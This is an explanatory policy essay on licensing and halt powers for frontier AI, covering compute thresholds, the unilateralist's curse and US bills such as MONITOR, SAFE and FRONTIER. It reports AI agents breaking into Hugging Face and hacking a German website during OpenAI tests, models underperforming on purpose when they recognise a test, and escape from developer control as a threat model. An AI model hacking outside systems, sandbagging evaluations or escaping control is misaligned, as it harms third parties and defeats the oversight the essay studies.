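# Prior approval for frontier AI training and release, and exceptions for defensive action

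## What prior approval and acting alone mean

Prior approval for frontier AI means that nobody may train or deploy a highly capable AI system until a named body permits it. That body may be an agency, commission, court or legislature, and its permission is often a licence. US law already requires approval from the Food and Drug Administration before a new medicine is sold, and a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before a reactor runs. As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires prior approval for AI models, though bills in Congress would.

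Unilateral action is the opposite of prior approval, because one actor decides to train or deploy without the consent of the others it puts at risk. That may be reckless, but it may also be the only way to respond to an attack in time. This is why people debating prior approval soon consider a defensive exception, a clause that lets an actor proceed without permission to stop or limit an attack or another urgent harm. Ratification is a stricter variant in which the actor may proceed first but must stop if it does not get approval within a fixed time.

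### From training run to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its day. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets them in a training run, a computation that repeatedly adjusts the numbers using a large amount of data. Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that the values are random at the start and the system can do nothing useful. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service.

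A developer's staff can use a model before any customer does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. Unlike customers, staff may work with versions that comply with any request, and may let the system write code on company servers or launch further training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, predicts that developers will first use the most advanced future systems internally. If so, a rule that applies only at release would miss an early and possibly long period of use.

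Release means making the model available to anyone outside the developer. A company that offers the model as an online service keeps the weights and can monitor its use, change it or switch it off. If the company publishes open weights instead, it gives up this control, because anyone can download them and nobody can recall the copies.

Regulators need some way to pick out the models that matter before anyone has tested them, and most have settled on the size of the training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums that the chips perform. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The usual estimate is

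training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Erben and colleagues show where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much again. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that peak, would need about 35 days for it.

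That figure is twelve times the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It is also just over the 10^26 at which a 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, required developers to report. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes both. The formula is crude but works well for ordinary designs. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25, while a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. Some models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters on each token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a 30% margin of error, so the provider of such a model could honestly report a number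 on either side of the European threshold.

Compute is a useful measure because it loosely predicts a model's ability. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the compute used to train it. With their exponent of about 0.054, ten times the compute cuts the error by some 12%. Developers can also estimate the total before a run begins, which is necessary for a rule that requires permission to train. A compute threshold can help an official choose which models to examine, but it is a poor guide to which ones to forbid. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and refinements after the main run can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. Heim and Koessler treat the threshold as a first filter, to be followed by tests of what the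 model can do.

### Four kinds of rule

Once officials know about a model, the law can treat it in four ways, which differ in who must act first and who bears the burden of delay.

| Rule | Who must move first | If officials do nothing | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer, who files a notice and carries on | The act goes ahead | The public |
| Prior approval | The developer, who applies and waits | The act stays forbidden | The developer, and anyone the model would have helped |
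| Power to halt | The government, which must spot the danger and issue an order | The act continues | The public |
| Liability after harm | The injured party, who must sue | The act continues | The injured party |

Notification is the most common of the four in current AI law. The European Union requires it above its compute threshold. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The act counts harm as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers do not have to wait for an answer under either law.

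A law can require prior approval at several points. Smith sketches a version in which Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. A lighter version requires a licence only for deployment but makes it conditional on how the training was done. The developer then doesn't have to wait before the run, but nobody supervises the run, and a thief can steal weights from an insecure cluster long before release. Much also depends on what happens when the licensing body doesn't answer an application. If the statute treats the application as granted after, say, 60 days, the public rather than the developer bears the risk of a slow review, and the licence becomes close to notification with a waiting period.

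Under a power to halt, training, internal deployment and release are lawful until an official issues a halt order. The European Commission says its own version of this power applies from 2 August 2026. It can require a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model from the market, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a power works well against an online service but is almost useless against open weights that thousands of people have already copied. It also depends on officials knowing what developers are doing. They can learn about released models from user reports, press coverage and outside research, but Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment leaves no such traces, so a regulator who isn't notified of it would rarely know when to act.

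Liability involves no official until a case reaches court, but it still gives developers a reason to prevent damage they expect to pay for. That incentive weakens if a developer thinks it might not be caught or might win in court, or if the damage would exceed its assets. Smith gives fear of severe harm as the main reason people support licensing over rules that apply only afterwards.

A legal system can combine these rules, as the European Union already does with notification and a power to halt. The column on delay matters most for emergencies, because prior approval is the only rule under which slow officials delay a person who wants to use a model for defence.

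### Developers, executives and states

Unilateral action occurs at three levels. A developer acts alone when it trains or releases a model on its own judgement. A government's executive branch acts alone when it builds a model, or uses one in its armed forces or intelligence services, without the consent of the legislature. A state acts alone when it does any of this, or allows its companies to, without the consent of other states that share the risk.

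A prior approval requirement can restrain one actor and leave others free to act alone. An agency that licenses companies restrains developers, but it belongs to an executive that may be using powerful models itself. The executive can also restrain developers to some extent without anyone else's approval. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* surveys the statutes available to a United States president. It notes that the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, might in theory let officials allocate scarce chips only to companies that met licensing conditions. The memorandum rates that step as unlikely and unprecedentedly aggressive, and concludes that a full licensing regime needs new legislation. Requiring the legislature's consent would bind the executive, but foreign governments would still have no say.

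### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) makes the standard argument against leaving each actor to its own judgement. Suppose that several actors could each take a step that affects everyone, and that all of them want to do good. Each estimates the step's value with random error. If the step is harmful, it still happens whenever the most optimistic actor mistakes it for a beneficial one. One of the paper's examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments are thought to have had it in the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced it together and published it because they judged that openness would do more good.

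If N actors can each act alone, and each has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five actors and p = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If the act needs majority approval instead, at least three of the five must make the same mistake, and the chance drops to about 0.9%.

Consent rules fail in the opposite way, by blocking useful acts. Suppose an act is useful, such as a measure that would stop an attack, and each of the five actors has the same 0.1 probability of wrongly judging it harmful. If all five must consent, at least one will mistakenly refuse and block the act 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and treat it as the same problem in reverse. Their real-world example is the veto in the United Nations Security Council.

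| Who decides | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance of blocking a useful act |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| One named actor decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must consent | 0.001% | 41% |

The row with a single decider is closest to a simple licensing agency. Having one decider removes most of the curse, and the quality of the outcome then depends entirely on how often that decider makes mistakes.

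These percentages are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how often AI developers misjudge a release. The model assumes that developers make errors independently, which is generous for companies that run similar tests and read the same research. If they all made the same errors, the chance of a wrong decision would be 10% under every rule in the table, and a vote would add nothing. The truth presumably lies between these two cases. The model also leaves out self-interest. A developer with a competitor close behind has reasons to proceed that have nothing to do with the common good, so the 41% looks too low.

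An actor who knows about the curse can correct for it without any law by requiring a stronger case before acting alone. In one version of the model, where both the true values and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a group of four does best if each member acts only when its own estimate is more than one standard deviation above zero. This takes self-discipline and some knowledge of how many others could act. Bostrom and colleagues therefore also consider deference to existing laws and institutions, but they note that where no international law applies, deferring to national law recreates the problem between nations, and the most optimistic government sets the outcome for all.

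The main objection is that much of what people now count as progress began with individuals who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done net harm if people had always followed it, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession against them. Their answer is that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped to restore the balance. The case for the principle therefore depends on circumstances, and it is stronger in frontier AI because commercial and national rivalry add to the curse’s bias towards acting, and published weights cannot be taken back if whoever released them was too optimistic. The same reasoning does not support requiring unanimous consent,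 least of all for defensive action.

### Three kinds of defensive action

"Defence" covers actions that have little in common beyond the word, and an exception written for one of them can easily let in another.

Early access for defenders means letting the people who protect computer networks, hospitals or power grids use a model before the public, including attackers, can. A developer whose new model is good at finding flaws in software might give it to the maintainers of that software for a few weeks. This is a release, because people outside the developer can use the model, but it is a narrow one. The developer can end it if it keeps the weights, and can plan it ahead, so there is usually time to ask for approval.

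An attack under way leaves much less time for approval. Suppose a developer or an agency has a model that no approval body has cleared, and believes that using it would stop an intrusion that is spreading by the hour. Others can check afterwards whether there was an attack, and the use can end when the attack does. Ratification, or approval after the fact, therefore suits this case better than the others.

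The third kind is training or releasing a model to answer a rival, in the belief that a competitor or hostile state will otherwise get there first. It may take months or years, and it rests on a guess about what the rival is doing in secret. The rival can make the same guess, so each side's defensive work gives the other a reason to hurry. Bostrom and colleagues describe how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues what he had realised, which started the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he had come to think that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon offensively.

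## The case for approval before training and release

Supporters of prior approval begin by arguing that some harms can't be repaired afterwards. A court can make a company pay for a faulty product, but it can't reverse an engineered epidemic or retrieve a model that has copied itself onto machines outside its developer's control. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that AI companies themselves see a good chance that human life ends if they succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Holding companies liable after release could not remedy that outcome, because nobody would be alive to sue.

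Even in a smaller disaster, the developer would pay for only part of the damage. Suppose a release would earn a company $1 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the expected harm exceeds the benefit unless the public gains at least $9 billion from the release. But if the company has only $50 billion in assets, courts can't collect more than that, and the company's expected loss is at most $500 million. The company can therefore expect to profit from the release even if it has estimated the risk honestly.

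Competition makes this worse. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California who has sponsored one of the 2026 bills, said in October that the industry has "too much of a collective action problem" to regulate itself. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports his argument that a company that takes extra time on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. A rule that binds all companies removes that disadvantage, at least within one country.

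The argument from open weights is about timing. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would then do, and q the chance that a review would catch the danger. Let r be the share of the harm that would happen before anyone could stop it by other means. If D is the cost of the delay, including the good the model would have done in the meantime, a review before release is worth having when

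p × q × r × H > D.

Suppose p = 1%, H = $1 trillion, q = 0.5 and D = $2 billion. Nobody can recall published weights, so r is close to 1 and the review prevents an expected $5 billion of harm, well above its cost. If the developer instead offers the model as an online service, and officials could shut it off after 5% of the harm had occurred, the review prevents an expected $250 million of harm, which is less than its cost. The case for prior approval is therefore much stronger for open weights, and for models that might escape, than for a service that somebody can switch off.

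Those numbers are made up, and nobody has good estimates of p or H. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, the incidents leading developers had disclosed by November 2026 involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. Supporters reply that a licensing system built after the first catastrophe would come too late. That is a fair reply, but it means their case rests more on forecasts than on past harm.

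### From a 2023 paper to a Senate bill

The standard version of the argument comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. The paper describes three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model in use, and the abilities spread quickly to others. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting to keep officials informed, and some means of enforcement, which might include licences.

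At that time the idea had industry support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models. Two senators from opposite parties, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, then made licensing the first item of a framework for an American AI law. In the version from Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license companies that build advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The framework would therefore have licensed the company and its procedures, and would have covered many systems well below the frontier.

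The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) was narrower and far more specific. Mitt Romney introduced it in the U.S. Senate in December 2024 with four colleagues from both parties. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have examined only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

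A developer under S. 5616 would run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results with a notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The office could then open a review, which it had to finish within 90 days. It would compare the model's dangerous outputs with a baseline of what a person could do without such a model. If the developer had not reduced the risk enough, the office could prohibit deployment, but only if it notified the developer within five days of finishing the review and explained its reasons. The developer could then ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary, either of which could take up to another 90 days. A developer that failed the first review, reapplied at once and passed the second could wait a little over six months.

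S. 5616 did not become law, and Hawley and Blumenthal took a more gradual route in 2025. Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would run a testing programme to give Congress evidence for later rules. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a compute threshold would have to take part before putting a model on the market. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a favourable reading by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that officials would owe Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and that the plan could include licensing. The bills of late 2026 return to proposing a power to refuse approval, and one of them extends it to models that no customer has used.

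### When to ask for permission

The earlier an approval body is involved, the more harm it can prevent and the less it knows about the model.

| Permission needed before | What the applicant can show | What officials can catch | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A plan covering the size of the run, the data, the security of the cluster and the containment of tests, with forecasts from smaller models | Weak security, unsafe test arrangements, and runs too dangerous to start | Abilities that nobody predicted |
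| Internal deployment | Test results for the finished model and a safety case for its use by staff | A model that could defeat its controls, or that would speed up AI research beyond human supervision | Theft or escape during training and testing, and misuse by outsiders |
| Release | Evidence that safeguards withstand hostile users, and plans for monitoring or for publishing weights | Misuse by customers, and irreversible publication | Anything that happened while only the developer had the model |

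A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators have long asked for something similar from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. For a model that will write code on company servers, the main claim might be that it won't attack computers elsewhere. The developer can support this claim by showing that the model lacks the skill, with evidence that experts tried hard to get an attack out of it and failed. If the model has the skill, the developer must show that its controls would prevent an attack. It might show that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor checks its actions, that staff can shut it down, and that a hostile test team couldn't get past any of these controls. The reviewer looks for the weakest step in the argument, and the developer must fix it.

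As models improve, fewer developers can honestly argue that a model lacks the skill to cause harm, so safety cases depend more on controls, which are also getting harder to check. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Safety cases are therefore least certain for the models that supporters of licensing worry about most.

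Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would also require government authorisation to develop advanced models below that level, and approval before deploying them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a milder proposal on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he would require a risk assessment before training and before internal deployment, and would let the government block models that fail independent tests. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

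The waiting period makes sense only as a rule on internal use. If a model can do most of the work of designing the next one, the developer can repeat this process, called recursive self-improvement, several times without releasing anything. An official who reviews only finished products would then see only the last model in the series.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation, which means breaking into systems through their flaws. OpenAI had not released the model involved.

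The episode is evidence that a developer can be wrong about its own containment. It is much weaker evidence that a model would attack a stranger without prompting, because the test prompted the agents to break into systems.

The attack supports the claim that an unreleased model can harm people who never agreed to the risk. A law that required approval only for release would not have prevented the attack. S. 5616 had this gap because it defined deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. Its test was also a poor fit, because the office would have measured how much a model helps a person cause harm, while the agents at Hugging Face caused the harm themselves.

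Approval before internal deployment might not have stopped the attack either, because developers run tests before applying, to gather evidence for the application. An approval body can't reasonably demand the results of a dangerous test before allowing the test. But when it approves the training run, it could set conditions for later testing, such as cutting off the agents being tested from outside systems and having someone independent try to break that isolation. This is the best argument for involving officials before training, and it doesn't depend on predicting what the model will be able to do. However, nobody can tell whether an inspector would have noticed the flaw that OpenAI's own staff missed.

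Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, describes a similar attack in May, in which OpenAI agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without disclosing it. A regulator that could only order a halt would not have known to order one during those weeks. A duty to report would solve much of that problem with less burden than a licence. A licence would add an outside examination of the company's arrangements before an accident.

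### What should trigger the duty

A licensing law has to identify the models it covers, and bills do this by compute, measured capability or the size of the developer.

Of these, only a compute threshold works before training, but it is also the easiest to avoid. A company can plan a run just below the threshold, or start from open weights that another developer trained. If the law counts only new computation, a company that starts from open weights has very little to count. The law can instead count all the computation that went into the model, but then officials need records from the original developer, who may be abroad.

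A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. Two years after a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a developer could match the models the law was written for with 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the threshold. Romney and his colleagues foresaw this problem. Their proposal would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, but Congress would have had to pass each change.

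Measured capability is closest to what people fear. For example, a law could require approval for any model, whatever its size, that gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon. Officials can't apply such a test before training, because the model doesn't exist yet. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, so a developer that would rather not reach the threshold for approval has a reason to stop testing early. Some models may recognise a test and perform below their ability. Once most new models reach a test's threshold, officials also need another test to identify the dangerous ones.

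A revenue threshold is simple to check and spares universities and small companies, but it measures the developer rather than the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026 on shutdown powers, shows how badly such a threshold can work. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. On that description, a new model would be exempt in its first months, and a model kept inside the company would be exempt for as long as it stayed there. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and it seems not to cover the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the sponsors introduced the bill.

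Lawmakers can close part of this gap by considering spending as well as revenue. Anthropic's framework, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue passed $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research passed $1 billion. The spending condition would cover a wealthy laboratory with no customers, but not a small team that publishes the weights of a dangerous model for free. A lower revenue threshold would help a little. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that one federal draft in 2026 set it at $50 million in gross revenue.

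Company size matters most in proposals to license companies themselves. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which she released as a framework in October 2026, is modelled on the oversight of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that Congress would decide whether any AI company valued at $1 billion or more could operate, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would still need separate approval before release, after tests in isolated government facilities. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it's not yet clear whether a bank or carmaker that trains its own large model would need a charter.

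A charter lets the government examine a company's finances, management and security once instead of with every model. But the charter lasts ten years, and a company that deserved it in the first year may be building something quite different by the third. So the charter can't replace approval of particular models, which is presumably why Jayapal's framework has both.

No single trigger is enough, so the most sensible approach is still the combination Heim and Koessler recommend, a compute filter followed by tests of the model. Revenue is a reasonable basis for fees and paperwork but a poor way to decide whether a dangerous model needs approval.

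### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Two proposals from late 2026 would turn much of this argument into law. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act) on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with the FRONTIER Act, a less prescriptive House bill. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

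MONITOR comes closest to an ordinary licence. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. Schiff had argued in September for truly independent monitors inside the companies and a law requiring every company to accept them. His main reason, given in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), was that developers were already losing control of groups of agents.

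The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. As Hashim and colleagues describe the Act, a developer would not need a licence for each release. If officials fell behind, a developer might therefore be able to release a model without waiting for their decision, whereas MONITOR would keep the model off the market until they approved it.

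SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates frontier models, control the pace of development. CAISI could make developers limit how fast capabilities grow or how many resources go into building new models, and it could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would have covered the harm to Hugging Face.

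Private testers can hire more quickly and pay more than government, but those that depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. It also warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, so government testing would need enough staff to keep up with every frontier release.

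SAFE would be slow to start because most of its measures, apart from an early emergency power, would begin 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in March 2027, routine testing before internal deployment would start in September 2028. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin argues that AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027, and that limits need to be in place within nine months at most. He is campaigning for such limits, and his date is a forecast. But even if AI systems reached that point a year later than he forecasts, SAFE's main duties would begin after the event they are meant to control.

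### One model under MONITOR

Suppose MONITOR is in force and a developer begins training a model on 1 March 2028. The model has 2 trillion parameters, and training it on 25 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^26 operations. On a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak, the run lasts about 87 days and ends in late May. The developer has not needed a licence to train the model, because MONITOR requires approval only for release.

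Staff start using the model immediately. It writes code on the company's servers and runs experiments for the next model, while a safety team tests whether it can break into computers. A containment failure like the one at OpenAI would happen during these weeks of internal use, before the licensing process has begun.

In early August the developer decides to sell access. An independent verification organisation tests the model under the Commerce regulator's evaluation system, and the regulator decides whether to approve it. If the decision takes 90 days, the time S. 5616 would have allowed, it comes in early November. By then customers have waited three months for the model, but the company's staff have had it for more than five and may have used it to build something better.

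Suppose the regulator refuses to license a model's release because users can too easily get past its safeguards against cyberattacks. The developer can strengthen the safeguards and apply again. In the meantime, the public cannot use the model, but if the licence covers only release, the developer can keep using it internally.

If the developer wants to publish the weights, the November decision is the last one anybody can enforce, so the regulator should demand much stronger evidence than it would for an online service. The simplest arrangement would be two separate approvals, with approval to publish coming only after some months of safe use as a service.

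Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have examined the same model in late May, before staff gave it access to company servers. They could have asked how the developer planned to isolate the agents in its own tests. But they would still have come too late to prevent a theft of the weights in the spring.

### After the November 2026 elections

Both proposals have better prospects than S. 5616 had, but neither is close to becoming law. The incoming House will have at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans, and the Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The old Congress ends in early January and its unfinished bills lapse, so Schiff will have to reintroduce MONITOR. Sanders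 plans to reintroduce his bill too, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

SAFE has not reached that stage. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and the relevant committees. SAFE is the only one of the three with a formal Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah, who argued that companies should show they have "done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use.

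President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every member votes, the Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Even without a veto, they would normally need four Republican senators to end debate. California could act sooner. Wiblin says its outgoing governor has recommended putting major AI companies under continuing independent evaluation and letting the state limit the computing power they devote to AI-run research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor has promised to carry out the plan.

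## The case for free release with a power to halt

Many people who accept that an AI model could cause a catastrophe still don't want every developer to wait for permission. None of the incidents leading developers had disclosed by November 2026 was a catastrophe, yet a prior-approval rule would have delayed all of their releases. If one new frontier model in fifty is dangerous and a review catches seven dangerous models in ten, officials would hold up 49 harmless models for every dangerous one and still approve three in ten of the dangerous ones. Supporters of a power to halt would rather let developers release their models and make the government act against the few that need stopping.

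The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with frontier models. If nobody can prove a model safe or dangerous, prior approval keeps it off the market, while a power to halt lets it stay on. American car regulation works much like a power to halt. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government can order a recall if a defect turns up.

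Officials also have better evidence after a release, when a popular model has millions of users and many outside researchers looking for its faults. A review team before release has only a few weeks and a limited number of testers. Officials must also give reasons to halt a model, but they can hold up a licence applicant they dislike by delaying their answer.

### The halt order in the FRONTIER Act

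The most detailed version of this idea is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026, H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Unlike the MONITOR Act, the bill would not require developers to get approval before release, but the Secretary of Commerce could stop them.

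The bill's power to halt is broader than Obernolte suggests in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), where he argues that the bill concentrates oversight on the largest developers and the most advanced models. The audit duties depend on a developer's revenue and spending, but the Secretary could halt the work of anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including a company with no revenue. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

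To issue a halt order, which the bill calls an emergency order, the Secretary must find that developing, deploying or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

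- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user

The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

The Secretary can order a whole model shut down or stop only particular uses, users or channels of access. An order can also forbid use without a stated safeguard. If a model were helping people design pathogens, for example, an order could bar the public from using it for biology and allow all other use.

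The Secretary must begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent to wait. The order takes effect as soon as officials serve it and lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model halted longer, the Secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force, with a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published test methods that are relevant to the finding, officials must apply them and attach the results.

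A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but every renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift an order early if the developer has met the order's conditions or the risk has passed. A developer can apply for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days.

If both sides take as long as the bill allows, an order runs as follows.

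| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Officials serve the provisional order, and it takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

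A developer can shorten the first stage by asking for a hearing at once. If it asks on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31, and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision. The Secretary can't then issue another provisional order on the same facts.

At the hearing, the Secretary has the burden of proof and must show the developer all the information behind the order. These protections are weaker than they seem, because the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence" and can choose the officer who conducts the hearing.

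No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of business before a judge saw the evidence. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court could ever review it on grounds other than the law's constitutionality.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a timetable within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, the usual one for federal agency decisions, the judge reviews whether the agency reasoned properly and does not decide the matter afresh. So although the government has to prove its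 case at its own hearing, a developer that sues has to show that the government erred.

A developer that defies an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A single continuing breach would therefore cost at most about $300 million a month, so a company whose model earned $1 billion a month could pay the penalty and still profit. The stronger deterrents are a court injunction, which the Attorney General can get without proving irreparable harm, and up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order.

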